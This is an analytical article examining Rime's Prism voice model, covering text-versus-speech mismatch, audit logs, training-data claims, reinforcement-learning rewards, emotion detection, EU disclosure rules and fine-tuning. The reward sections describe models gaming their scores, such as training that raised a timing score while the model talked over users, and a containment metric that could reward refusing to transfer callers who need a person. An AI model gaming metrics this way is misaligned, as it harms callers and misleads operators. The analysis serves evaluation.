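Reviewing every word of the text is the same as reviewing every word the caller hears only if the voice follows the text exactly. *TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for spoken language models, tested this for 12 models. The researchers transcribed each spoken reply with speech recognition software and compared the result with the reply that the model had written:

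| Model | Match between written and spoken reply |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.83% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 98.06% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97.86% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 94.45% |
| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 83.34% |
| Mimo-Audio-Instruct | 31.61% |

A 98% match understates the model's accuracy, because the recognition software makes mistakes of its own and each one counts against the model. But if two words in a hundred really did differ, and the errors fell at random, about one 12-word sentence in five would contain an error. Most of these errors would be harmless, with exceptions such as a skipped "not" or a garbled amount.

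Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni report says that skipped words, wrong pronunciations and ambiguous numbers occur because text and speech tokens arrive at different rates, and that its ordering rule reduces these faults. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) says that a synthesizer trained on inaccurate transcripts will also make subtle pronunciation errors and slur some words.

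In *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation*, Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026) put spoken arithmetic questions to two models that alternate between text and audio tokens, and scored the text and the transcribed speech separately. Baichuan-Audio answered correctly in text 53.85% of the time and in speech 50.14%. For Step-Audio-2-mini, the figures were 32.45% and 28.67%. After they retrained Step-Audio-2-mini to write better answers, its text accuracy rose to 58.92%, but its speech accuracy rose only to 36.16%. On at least 22% of the questions, the retrained model's text was right and its speech, as transcribed, was wrong. Checking only the text would have missed these errors and overstated the improvement in speech.

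The same experiments are relevant to Rime's claim that generating text first makes replies more accurate. When Step-Audio-2-mini answered in text alone, it got 75.32% of the questions right, more than twice its score when it also had to speak. Tan and colleagues point out that in this design the model's own audio tokens become part of the input for its next words. Writing text helps a speech model, as Kyutai found, but mixing audio tokens into that text can still make its answers much less accurate. A separate Thinker should reduce this problem because it can write without audio tokens mixed into its text.

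Rime's best answer would be that good systems already keep close to their text, and that a company can check for any remaining differences by transcribing the agent's own audio. This is slow for the first sentence of a reply. Qwen3-Omni needs about 0.47 seconds to generate each second of speech, so the refund promise would take nearly 1.9 seconds to produce, or about 0.75 seconds with Qwen3.5-Omni, plus the time for transcription. Later sentences could be checked this way while the first one plays. For the first sentence, a company would probably have to compare the audio with the text after the call, which is too late to help that caller but still allows the company to correct the system.

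### Tone that the text does not show

"I understand, and I'm sorry" can sound kind or bored, and a guardrail that checks only the text will approve both. In *TELEVAL*, the empathy of a model's words was a poor guide to the emotion in its voice. MiniCPM-o-2.6 scored 52% for the text of its replies to callers whose words showed their feelings and 28% for the emotion of its voice. Freeze-Omni scored 24% and 39%. The two scores come from different methods, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the model with the higher text score had the lower voice score.

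One remedy is to have the model write its intended tone as text. In *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), the Thinker can put a short speaking instruction before the words it applies to, and the Talker follows it. A company could log these instructions, or block a cheerful one before bad news. Nobody has shown that Prism works this way, and an instruction to sound calm doesn't guarantee that the voice will. JoyAI-Talker's instructions are also optional, and without one the Talker infers a style from the text.

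Another model can also judge the generated audio. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests audio language models as safety judges. They receive a conversation as audio, a transcript or both, and rate it from 0 to 1. Like transcribing the agent's speech, this can only be done after the audio is generated, so it suits later sentences and reviews after the call.

### What the audit log contains

Rime advertises "flawless auditability" on the grounds that Prism writes the text of a reply before speaking it. That text is a useful record of what the model wrote, but it may include words that were never spoken if the caller interrupted.

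Suppose the shop's limit were higher and the guardrail approved the refund. Two seconds into the sentence, the caller says "hang on" and the voice stops. The caller has heard only "I will refund the full forty", but the log also contains a promise to pay by Friday. If the money arrives on Monday and the caller complains, the log supports the complaint more strongly than the call itself did. If the caller interrupted an insurance disclosure, the log would instead favor the insurer, because it would show that the agent had read out a warning the caller never heard.

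This happens more often when the text runs further ahead of the sound. Moshi's text stays within a frame or so of the sound, so its log would end close to the last word spoken, but a guardrail has hardly any time to act. Thinker–Talker leaves plenty of time for a guardrail, but also a lot of unspoken text after each interruption. A fairly simple fix is for the software that plays the audio to mark the last word the caller could have heard, since it tracks how much it has played. Keeping the recording as well would settle most disputes, but it would mean storing more private data.

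A bigger gap is that writing a reply as text before speaking it leaves no record of the caller's request. A model that takes in sound directly doesn't need to transcribe the caller, and Kyutai chose not to have Moshi do so. Rime's separate transcription service could transcribe the request, but the transcript would be a second system's interpretation of the call. If the transcript reads "the first one" and Prism refunded the second, an engineer can't be sure which system made the mistake. A cascaded pipeline avoids this doubt because its language model acts on the transcript itself.

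### A misheard request

The hardest error to catch is an acceptable reply to the wrong request. If the caller says "don't refund the second one" over a bad line and the model misses the "don't", it may write "I'll refund the second payment now." The payment exists and the amount is under the limit, so the reply satisfies every rule about its wording.

This problem can be more dangerous in medicine. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, describes a hypothetical phone service that follows up in Somali with patients after surgery. Hussein argues that a clinic should not deploy the service if it misses a warning sign in what a patient says, however good its average results are. The proposed test covers the whole path from the patient's words to what the patient understands and does afterwards, whereas checking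 replies alone covers only part of it. Nobody has tried the test yet.

Even a correct transcript can leave out information that affects how the agent should respond. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) includes test items in which the words and the sound of a request call for different responses. "How many of these tablets can I take?" might need one answer for an adult and another for a small child. A guardrail that checks only the text of the agent's reply cannot detect whether an adult or a child asked.

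A company can have a separate system transcribe the caller and stop the agent whenever its planned action doesn't match the transcript. This would catch many errors, though both systems may mishear the same noisy word. Asking the caller to confirm is more reliable, and a question like "You'd like me to refund the second payment, is that right?" takes about four seconds to ask.

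## What Prism was trained on and whether it can hear emotion

How well Prism understands a caller depends heavily on its training recordings, which Rime says were human conversations from its own studios. Many speech models learn largely from narration, which is far easier to get.

### Why conversation is harder to collect than narration

Developers can match an audiobook recording to the text of the book, but someone has to transcribe a conversation. Clifford told the Convo AI World Podcast that Rime's transcripts also mark every "um" and false start. A drawn-out "er", for example, can mean that the speaker is about to say something, and a phone agent that misses it may interrupt.

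A full-duplex model like Moshi also needs conversations with each speaker on a separate channel, because it takes in one person's audio and predicts the other's. If a customer says "mm-hm" while an employee reads out an order, a single track has no marker of who made which sound. Separate channels also let developers train on the same call twice, once with each speaker as the agent. Software can split a mixed track afterwards, but Kyutai lost the overlapping speech when it tried this.

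Suitable collections are rare. When NVIDIA built PersonaPlex, it found few conversations that covered a broad range of topics and emotions and included interruptions and pauses, so it used Fisher, the same collection of phone calls that Kyutai had used. Fisher dates from 2004 and contains only 2,000 hours of audio.

### Rime's recording studio

Rime's founders made up for the shortage by recording people themselves. Clifford said on the podcast that they built vocal booths in their San Francisco basement for about $5,000, with advice from consultants who normally worked on million-dollar studios. They wanted recordings of people talking with a friend or relative rather than actors reading lines. The founders still had other jobs, but they collected ten hours of data a day. At first they typed the transcripts themselves, then trained a speech recognition model to help. Rime is still recording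 and now also hires studios in other parts of the world.

Clifford told Weights & Biases, which makes tools for training AI models, that Rime's annotators label laughter, coughs and sneezes with 98 to 100% accuracy. These labels help a model produce a natural laugh, but they are less useful for understanding what a caller's laugh means. For example, a caller who laughs on hearing about a second charge probably isn't amused.

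Clifford objects to audiobooks as training data because of who is speaking as well as how they speak. As a doctoral student, Clifford worked on networks that infer a speaker's traits from a few seconds of sound. Such a network could identify gender with about 99.8% accuracy but did worse on real-world recordings, especially of speakers of African-American English. Clifford attributed this to the public datasets, which came from people who volunteer to read audiobooks, a small and unusual group.

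That is good evidence of a gap in the data, but it comes from sorting speakers into categories, a much simpler task than holding a conversation. Clifford has also acknowledged that scripted recordings contain acted emotion, which an agent needs for lines like "I'm so sorry to hear that," and that unscripted speech is hard to learn from. In Cerebral Valley's *Rime*, Clifford said the first model Rime trained with its early customers wasn't very good.

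### Thousands of hours or millions?

In its launch release, Rime gives two very different sizes for its data. It says Prism's base model learned from "millions of hours" of conversations captured in its studios, but later says it built those studios to capture "thousands of hours" of conversation with separate channels.

One million hours is about 114 years of sound. Rime would have needed about 24 studios running day and night to record that much between the start of 2022, the year it was founded, and Prism's launch in October 2026. "Millions" means at least two million hours, which would take twice as many studios.

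| Recording schedule, from January 2022 to the launch | Total hours |
|---|---|
| One studio, 10 hours a day | 17,600 |
| One studio, 24 hours a day | 42,300 |
| Ten studios, 10 hours a day each | 176,000 |
| 24 studios, 24 hours a day each | 1,014,000 |

Clifford's figure of ten hours a day fits the first row, and therefore "thousands" of hours. Neither an earlier start nor a different way of counting would close the gap. Clifford dates the idea for the studio to about 2020, and two more years at the same pace would bring the first row to about 25,000 hours. If Rime counted each speaker's channel separately, every total would double.

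Rime's July funding announcement also points to the smaller number. Rime planned to use part of its $24 million round to expand its conversational dataset tenfold. If it already had a million hours, it would have had to record nine million more, and even the whole $24 million would have paid only $2.67 per new hour for two speakers, a studio and transcription. If it had 17,600 hours, the same money would have paid about $150 per new hour, which is much more realistic. The expanded dataset would still hold only 176,000 hours, and Rime launched Prism in October, only months after announcing the plan.

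The most likely explanation is that Rime used millions of hours of general audio to teach the model how speech sounds, then thousands of hours from the studios to teach it how conversations work. This is an inference, but published models follow a similar pattern. Kyutai trained Moshi on 7 million hours of general audio, then on Fisher's 2,000 hours, and finally on about 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation, generated by a text-to-speech model that had learned from 170 hours of recordings with separate channels. NVIDIA lists internet-scale data, audiobooks, Fisher and studio recordings as training data for its VoiceChat model. Rime also trained Arcana in stages. According to VentureBeat, it began with a large set of text and audio pairs, continued with its own dataset and finished with the speakers it considered best.

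If this is right, Rime was wrong to say that the millions of hours came from its studios. It would still have to explain where they came from, because in the same release it contrasts its recordings with "scraped web data". They could be licensed recordings. Customers' calls seem less likely, since Clifford said that Rime supplies the voice the customer hears in those calls, which doesn't require recording the customer.

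The source of the recordings matters to a hospital or bank that has to know whether the speakers consented. It also affects what the model can learn. Two friends chatting in a quiet booth interrupt each other naturally, but they seldom get as angry as a customer disputing a bill, and the recording lacks the background noise of a call made from a bus. Prism may have learned much more about taking turns than about angry customers from the studio recordings.

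### Scoring a conversation

Rime says that it refined Prism with reinforcement learning (RL), using thousands of hours of human conversations. It calls the method proprietary and has not disclosed what it scored. In a method common in published research, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model continues the same conversation several times and a program scores each attempt. It then compares each score with the others:

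$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a customer says "I was charged twice" and the model tries four replies. One starts promptly and scores 0.9, two start late and score 0.5 each, and one talks over the customer and scores 0.1. The mean is 0.5, so training makes the prompt reply more likely and the interruption less likely. The two late replies have an $A_i$ of zero, so they have no effect.

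Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for each attempt. A program can score timing and interruptions from a recording's timestamps, and it can score a task such as issuing a refund by checking the billing system. There is no similar record for scoring empathy. Boysen writes that Rime concentrates on problems that are hard to verify, such as whether a customer felt heard.

One substitute is the caller's behavior. Clifford said on the podcast that restaurant voices do best when they sound a little bored, and promised that such a voice would get about 20% of callers to say thank you, up from none. This is a sales pitch without published data, but a program could easily count the thank-yous.

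Another substitute is an AI judge that listens to the reply, but current judges depend heavily on the words. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges' ratings of synthetic voices with those of human listeners. The average correlation on expressiveness was 0.47, but it fell to 0.25 when cases where the text or instructions made the intended emotion obvious were excluded. An agent trained to score well with such a judge might use sympathetic words in an indifferent voice.

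Rime says that its RL training improves containment, the share of calls that the agent finishes without a human employee. Containment is easy to measure and valuable to a business, but it is risky to use as a score because it rises both when the agent solves the problem and when it refuses to transfer a caller who needs a person. Depending on the definition, it may also include callers who give up and hang up.

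### What happens when a model learns from its timing

Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed in *ASPIRin* how a reasonable score can make a full-duplex model worse. They trained Moshi on 43 hours of natural conversation with separate channels, cut into about 1,300 two-minute clips. Their score depended on when the model spoke, not on what it said. It was the product of two shares: the share of the model's utterances that overlapped the user's speech by no more than a second, and the share that began within a second of the user's last words.

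They tried three kinds of training. The first was ordinary imitation of the recordings. The second was standard GRPO, which adjusts the probability of every text token. The third was their own method, ASPIRin, which groups all tokens into "speak" and "stay silent" and adjusts only the choice between the two. They then ran each version on a public test of conversational timing:

| Result | Moshi before training | Imitation | Standard GRPO | ASPIRin |
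|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took over while the user was only pausing | 49.5% | 63.9% | 70.4% | 48.6% |
| Took over when an "mm-hm" would have been enough | 43.6% | 92.7% | 70.9% | 36.4% |
| Took its turn when the user had finished | 74.8% | 72.3% | 85.7% | 76.5% |
| Quality of its reply after an interruption, out of 5 | 3.89 | 0.44 | 3.25 | 3.73 |

With standard GRPO, the model answered interruptions in 0.61 seconds, compared with 1.16 for Moshi, but it also took over during many more pauses. During training, the total score rose even though the part that penalized interruptions got worse. The model's responses also became less coherent. When a user suggested talking about exercise routines, it rambled about a friend's dog and kept repeating "you know".

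ASPIRin largely avoided this damage, cutting the share of repeated two-word sequences from 11.7% under standard GRPO to 5.4%. But its gains over the original Moshi were modest, and on a second set of pauses, made with synthetic speech, it took over slightly more often than before training. Hsiao and colleagues also generated only two attempts per group, so the formula above gives the better one the same boost whether it scores 0.01 or 0.9 higher. Small chance differences in timing therefore count as much as real improvements.

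The result shows a risk in training an agent to eliminate dead air, because a model can fill silence by talking through the caller's pauses or padding its replies as well as by answering sooner. In its launch release, Rime reported less dead air in the trial with Revmo but gave no count of interruptions, so readers can't tell which of these Prism learned to do.

A better-designed score can achieve more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model only in short windows around the moments when a person in a recorded conversation began to speak, said "mm-hm" or was interrupted. Each kind of moment had its own score. For starting a turn, it was

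$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is how many seconds earlier or later than the person the model started, and $\sigma$ sets the tolerance, which can differ for early and late starts. With a tolerance of half a second, a model that starts half a second late scores 0.61, and one that starts a full second late scores 0.14. A separate penalty applied when the model kept talking after an interruption.

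On a test with hesitant speakers, the training cut the model's average delay from 7.33 seconds to 0.24. The model was unusually slow before the training, so Moshi's 0.44 seconds on the same test is a more informative comparison. The trained model began 5% of its turns while the user was still speaking, down from 8% before training and compared with 12% for Moshi. Its answers to factual questions improved slightly, so training on timing doesn't have to make a model less capable. An AI judge preferred the trained model in 76.9% of comparisons on Fisher conversations, but it used timestamps and transcripts without the audio. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not capture a user's intent, a speaker's style or cultural differences in timing.

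Rime emphasizes data, and good recordings of conversation are necessary, but both experiments also suggest that a model can learn the wrong things from them. In Li and colleagues' study, imitating natural conversations without RL raised the average delay to 14.24 seconds. Hsiao and colleagues' imitation-trained model replied to interruptions with near gibberish.

*Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports that in GRPO experiments, training mostly changed how readily a model stopped when a user talked over it, without making it better at telling an interruption from an "mm-hm". No setup reduced both missed interruptions and unnecessary stops on more than one model. The formula for $A_i$ explains part of the problem. If every attempt in a group makes the same mistake, all the scores are equal, so $R_i - \mu$ is zero and the model learns nothing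 from that group. Li and colleagues' model gave up its turn in time in 100% of cases, but a model that stopped at every sound would do that too.

### Detecting frustration and responding to it

Rime describes Prism's emotional understanding as "human-grade" and says it helps support customers and route their calls, but Rime's release included no test result for this. The claim covers both recognizing frustration in a caller's voice and doing something useful about it, and a model can have one ability without the other.

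A model has to detect emotion very accurately before a company can safely use it to route calls. Suppose 50 of 1,000 callers are frustrated, and a model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 45 frustrated callers and 95 calm ones, so about two thirds of the people it sent to a specialist wouldn't need one. These rates are invented, but any detector of something uncommon has the same problem.

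A correct detection can also lead to a poor response. Someone calling for the third time about the same double charge mainly wants the refund, and an agent that spends twenty seconds apologizing will make matters worse. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) reports that current voice systems can detect emotion in speech but often respond as if they had only a transcript. Written instructions to pay attention to the caller's tone helped only partly and inconsistently. This partly supports Rime's argument that companies need to change a model's weights, though it doesn't show that doing so would work.

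The largest recent test of these abilities comes from Hume, a voice AI company that also sells evaluations. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) illustrates the test with an example in which a bank's agent asks a customer whether they recognize a suspicious transaction, and the customer answers with a hesitant "yes". A careful employee would ask again because of the hesitation, which wouldn't appear in a transcript.

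Ayllon and colleagues tested 15 speech-to-speech setups in 50 scenarios. Ten were models that take in audio and produce speech themselves, including systems from Google and OpenAI as well as Moshi and PersonaPlex. The other five were pipelines. Every system heard the same recorded callers, some of them hostile, in a hurry or on a bad phone line. Human listeners who didn't know which system they were hearing gave 48,053 ratings of 1,143 replies. These were the two highest average scores in each category:

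| What listeners judged | Highest | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to an emotionally ambiguous caller | Inworld pipeline with GPT-4o, 3.36 | GPT-Realtime-2, 3.34 |
| Noticing when the caller's tone contradicts a "yes" | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 3.76 | GPT-Realtime-2, 3.74 |
| Staying useful on difficult calls | Gemini 2.5 Flash Native, 4.02 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 3.89 |
| Sounding natural on difficult calls | Deepgram pipeline with GPT-4o Mini, 4.27 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 4.19 |
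| Bringing a hostile caller back to the problem | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 3.77 | Two Deepgram pipelines, 3.66 |

A pipeline ranked highest in the first row by a tiny margin, although its language model probably had little or no access to the caller's tone. An agent that always asks "are you sure?" could also do well there without detecting any emotion. A good response is therefore weak evidence that a system detected emotion in the caller's voice.

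To test this more directly, Ayllon and colleagues gave each system the same requests once as audio and once as a transcript. If a system uses tone, it should do better with the audio. On nine scenarios with naturalistic speech, four of the 15 systems did better with audio, ten did worse and one scored the same. On ten scripted scenarios, ten did better and five did worse. Nine systems did better with audio on one set and worse on the other. GPT-Realtime-2 gained 0.17 points from audio on both sets, and the three Gemini models gained almost nothing on either.

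With so few scenarios, chance could explain many of the switches. Scripted callers may also express their feelings more clearly than real ones, which would fit Clifford's warning about acted speech. A speech-to-speech design gives a model access to the caller's tone, but many models with this access make little use of it.

Hume's test didn't include Prism or any other Rime product. Hume published the results in July 2026, three months before Rime launched Prism. OpenAI and Google have also released newer voice models since then. To support its "human-grade" claim, Rime could run the same comparison of audio and transcript on Prism and have people answer the same calls.

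### What callers in the EU have to be told

A company that uses Prism to detect frustration in the EU must legally tell its callers. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who deploys an emotion-recognition system to inform the people exposed to it that it is in operation, except where the law permits the system for detecting or investigating crimes.

The Act defines an emotion-recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the sound of a voice. Inferring from a raised voice that a caller is angry counts, but only detecting the raised voice doesn't. A pipeline that looks for angry words in a transcript would probably fall outside the definition. Prism would be harder to exclude, since Rime advertises the model's ability to understand customers' emotions.

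The duty falls on the company that answers the calls, even if Rime runs the model. That company has to give the notice clearly, no later than the caller's first exposure to the system. Telling callers that they are speaking to an AI is a separate requirement, so "you're talking to an automated assistant" would not be enough.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. If Prism transferred a call to an employee and kept analyzing both voices, the company could lawfully monitor the caller's frustration, with notice, but not the employee's.

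## Fine-tuning Prism on a company's own calls

Rime promotes Prism mainly as a model that companies can customize, calling it "the only model that is dynamically trained on your own calls" in the launch release. But the Japanese news site GIGAZINE reported that Rime was still building the fine-tuning API with trial customers. Rime's changelog had no entry on fine-tuning as of 23 November, although Rime had evidently done the fine-tuning itself for its trial with Revmo.

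Rime doesn't explain what "dynamically" means in its claim. Prism might keep learning from new calls while in service, or Rime might only train a new version occasionally. The difference would matter to a hospital that has spent a month testing one version, because continuous training would keep replacing the tested model with an untested one. A model that learns from its own calls can also learn its mistakes as if they were correct.

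### What a prompt can't change

A prompt is text that the model receives at the start of every call. It changes the model's input but not its weights, so it suits rules and facts, such as a $25 refund limit or the shop's opening hours. If the return period drops from 30 days to 14, an employee edits one line of the prompt.

Fine-tuning changes what the model is likely to do before it reads any instruction. Suppose a pharmacy's callers read an eight-digit prescription number off a bottle, and most of them pause in the middle to turn the bottle around. A developer can prompt the model to wait for the full number, but the model still has to recognize from the sound that the number is unfinished. Training on thousands of these calls makes it more likely to stay silent during that pause. Fine-tuning also helps the model adapt to local street names, regional accents and how fast the customers talk,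 all of which are hard to describe in writing.

People can read a prompt, which is an advantage over fine-tuning that Rime's pitch omits. A compliance officer can find the sentence about refunds in a prompt, but has to test a fine-tuned model to find out how the training changed its handling of refunds. Rime criticizes its rivals' models as "opaque black boxes", but fine-tuning spreads changes over millions of weights, and nobody can read those either.

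### Preparing 10,000 calls

Rime has not disclosed how it fine-tunes Prism, how many calls it needs or which weights it changes. The most useful public guide to fine-tuning speech-to-speech models in general is Kyutai's *Moshi-Finetune*, which provides code and instructions for adapting Moshi. A shop with 10,000 recorded calls of four minutes each would have about 667 hours of audio.

The shop first has to choose which calls to use, because the model will imitate whatever the employees did in them. Keeping only calls in which employees solved the customer's problem would skew the sample. Say 500 of the 10,000 callers were angry, and employees solved the problem for 40% of them and 80% of everyone else. The filter would keep 200 angry callers out of 7,800, reducing their share from 5% to 2.6%. The model would then train on the fewest examples of the callers Rime most wants it to handle well.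 These rates are invented, but any filter based on success will tend to remove difficult calls.

Each recording then needs the two speakers on separate channels. Kyutai's code uses the left channel for the voice the model should learn and the right for the user. Swapping them would train the model to speak as the customer. If the shop's phone system mixed both sides into one track, splitting them with software may lose the overlapping speech.

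Another problem is that the left channel contains dozens of employees with different voices and headsets. A shop that wants one consistent voice could re-record the employees' side with a synthesizer, but it would lose some of their natural timing. Rime sells synthesizers, so it is well placed to do this, but it hasn't said that it does.

A company has to remove private details from both the transcript and the audio. Deleting a card number from the text achieves little if the model still trains on the spoken digits. Replacing the digits with a beep could teach the model to beep, so it is better to insert an invented number read at the same pace. If 10,000 calls contain five private details each, software that catches 99% of them will still leave 500 in the training set.

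Next, the transcript needs a timestamp for every word, which a script in Kyutai's code can generate automatically. Moshi works in frames of 80 milliseconds, so if an employee starts saying "refund" 62 seconds into a call, the word belongs at frame 775. If the timestamps were 0.4 seconds late, the text would come five frames after the sound, and the model would learn to start speaking words before writing them. For Prism, that would undermine the text check that Rime advertises. A model that writes whole sentences in advance would be less sensitive to small timing errors.

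Recordings also lack the queries that a business agent needs to learn to make. When an employee says "let me check that for you", the audio contains only typing and then an answer. To teach a model when to look up an order, the shop would have to match each call with the logs of its billing or order system.

### Training and testing

The shop should set aside some calls for testing, say 1,000, before training on the other 9,000. It should keep all of a customer's calls in the same group. Otherwise, someone who phoned three times about the same double charge could appear in both groups, and the test would partly measure what the model had memorized.

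During training, the model repeatedly predicts the employee's next token, given everything so far on both channels. The training program penalizes it according to the probability $p_t$ that it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\sum_t w_t \ln p_t$$

The penalty is 2.3 if the model gave the right token a 10% chance, and 0.92 if it gave it 40%. The weights $w_t$ set how much each kind of token counts. Kyutai gives extra weight to the semantic token and less to padding, since a model could otherwise score well by mostly predicting that no word comes next.

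With Kyutai's recommended settings, the computing is modest:

| One pass through 9,000 calls | Amount | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 600 hours | 9,000 × 4 ÷ 60 |
| Pieces of 100 seconds | 21,600 | 2,160,000 seconds ÷ 100 |
| Training steps | 1,350 | 21,600 ÷ 16 pieces per step |
| Tokens | 243 million | 2,160,000 × 12.5 frames × 9 tokens |
| Time on one NVIDIA H100 chip | 5.6 hours | 243 million ÷ 12,000 per second |

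A shop could fine-tune the model on one chip rented for an evening. Choosing, cleaning and labeling the calls accounts for nearly all of the cost, and Rime hasn't said whether it or the customer does that work. Shortening the 100-second pieces of training audio would save memory, but Kyutai warns that it may also make the finished model fall silent sooner in conversation, which would be a serious fault in a four-minute call.

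The 1,000 held-out calls are then used to check whether what the model has learned applies to calls it wasn't trained on. If its penalty keeps falling on the training calls but starts rising on the held-out ones, the model is memorizing its training data. Kyutai's code can run this check at regular intervals.

However, a low penalty only means that the model predicts what employees did. The customer's side of a recording stays the same even if the model replies differently. If the tuned model asks "which card did you use?" where the employee asked "is it the second charge?", the recorded customer still answers "yes". To learn whether the model can finish a call, the shop needs to test it with simulated callers or in a small live trial.

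### Low-rank adaptation

Changing all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory and leaves each customer with a full copy of the model. Kyutai's guide therefore recommends low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices and $s$ sets the strength of the change. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they contain

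$$16 \times 4{,}096 + 4{,}096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$$

numbers, which is 0.8% of the original. $A$ reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 16, and $B$ expands those 16 into a correction for the output. The correction can therefore vary in only 16 independent directions. Kyutai recommends rank 128 for quick training, which needs 1,048,576 new numbers for the same matrix, or 6.25%.

That is often enough to change a voice or a style, but it doesn't guarantee a new skill. The *i-moshi* project trained Moshi on about 1,400 hours of Italian dialogue at rank 128, more than twice as much audio as the shop has. Its developer said the fifth attempt had an Italian accent but "an english brain", and called it useless. The cause could have been the rank, the data or the settings. *Moshika Swahili Speech-to-Speech* describes an adaptation to Swahili with the same code, so other developers have at least attempted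 equally large changes. Teaching a model better manners in English is a much smaller change.

LoRA would suit a company in Rime's position because one copy of the base model could serve many customers, each with a small file of additions. A customer could also undo a bad update by going back to the previous file. But the additions work only with the base model they were trained on. If Rime uses LoRA, any customer moving to the new Prism model in November would have had to repeat the training and the tests. Full fine-tuning has the same drawback, and it would also require a complete model for each customer.

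### Was Prism the first?

Rime's claim to have the first fine-tunable speech-to-speech model would be false without the word "frontier". Kyutai (2025) announced its tuning code for Moshi on 1 April 2025, with an example trained on only 20 hours of dialogue. Pilchen, who contributed to the code, lists the release under 20 April, which is still 18 months before Prism.

People used this method, or similar ones, before Prism to make the Japanese version of Moshi and NVIDIA's PersonaPlex. Kyutai's *moshika-rl-seamless* is a version of Moshi with further RL training. Other models with public weights can also take in and produce speech. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) adapted two of them, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*.

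Rime's claim that Prism is the "only" model trained on a customer's own calls is weaker still, because it omits the word "frontier" and so also covers models like Moshi. Any company with two-channel recordings of its calls and a rented chip could have trained Moshi on them. Rime could defend the claim only by giving the word "dynamically" a specific meaning.

Whether Prism is the first fine-tunable frontier model of its kind depends on what counts as a frontier model, and the industry has no agreed definition. Amazon (2025) used "frontier" to describe the speech generation of its own model, Nova Sonic. Rime gives no test score that a model must reach to qualify, and it hasn't disclosed Prism's size. The release also calls Prism the first fine-tunable "enterprise-grade" model of its kind, but that term is no more precise. Deepgram, another voice AI company, was already using it for its speech-to-speech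 work in February 2025.

"Frontier" could reasonably refer to the leading commercial models, which customers normally use through the maker's servers. The claim would then be false if OpenAI, Google or Amazon had let customers fine-tune a live voice model before 28 October 2026.

The evidence on whether OpenAI's voice models can be fine-tuned is old or ambiguous. In the forum thread *Can't access my fine-tuned model with an API call*, a developer tried to use a fine-tuned text model with OpenAI's live voice service, which accepted only two standard preview models. Developers in *Fine-Tuning OpenAI's Real-Time API for Native Speech-to-Speech Audio Generation* asked for the feature, and one person who replied assumed it wasn't possible because OpenAI's list of tunable models didn't include the voice model. Both threads concern early versions of the service. The later product page for OpenAI's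 *gpt-realtime* lists a fine-tuning endpoint, but the list probably covers all of OpenAI's services, because it also includes embeddings and image generation, which a voice model doesn't offer.

Amazon poses the more serious challenge to Rime's claim. Its cloud division, AWS, launched a speech-to-speech model, *Nova 2 Sonic*, on 2 December 2025, but the extensive fine-tuning it advertises is for a different model, Nova 2 Lite. VentureBeat reported that AWS also has a service, Nova Forge, that lets companies build their own versions of Nova models. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, presented it as a way to get a "frontier model" that understands a company's data. If Forge covers Sonic, Amazon was ahead of Rime and described its service in nearly the same words. Otherwise, Rime's claim holds against Amazon.

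Rime's strongest argument is that a research model with downloadable weights needs much more work before it becomes a product. Moshi's language model is small, and neither Moshi nor PersonaPlex came first or second in any category of Hume's listening test. A business that fine-tunes either one must also build the phone connection, the software tools and the safety checks. Developers can also stop releasing weights. Bartlett (2026) noted in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* that Voxtral 3, released the week before Prism, was the first Voxtral model that users couldn't download.

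On that view, Rime may have been the first company to sell a speech-to-speech model for business calls and offer to fine-tune it for the buyer. That would be an achievement, though a smaller one than the headline suggests, and even "offer" is a generous description while the API is unfinished. Rime's lead may not last long. Scaled Cognition released a low-cost voice model for customer service eight days before Prism came out (Gillin, 2026, *Scaled Cognition targets customer service with low-cost voice model*).

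### Bad habits, lost skills and leaked details

Fine-tuning by imitation copies what employees do, including habits their managers dislike. If employees routinely talk over customers to keep calls short, the model will learn that interrupting is normal. If they promise refunds "by Friday" without checking, it will learn to do the same. Good selection removes the worst calls, but a filter that compares employees with each other won't catch a habit they all share.

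Timing is especially easy to damage in fine-tuning. Hsiao and colleagues found that imitation training made Moshi much more likely to take over the conversation when an "mm-hm" would have been enough. A company whose fine-tuned model has the right vocabulary might not notice such damage until customers complain.

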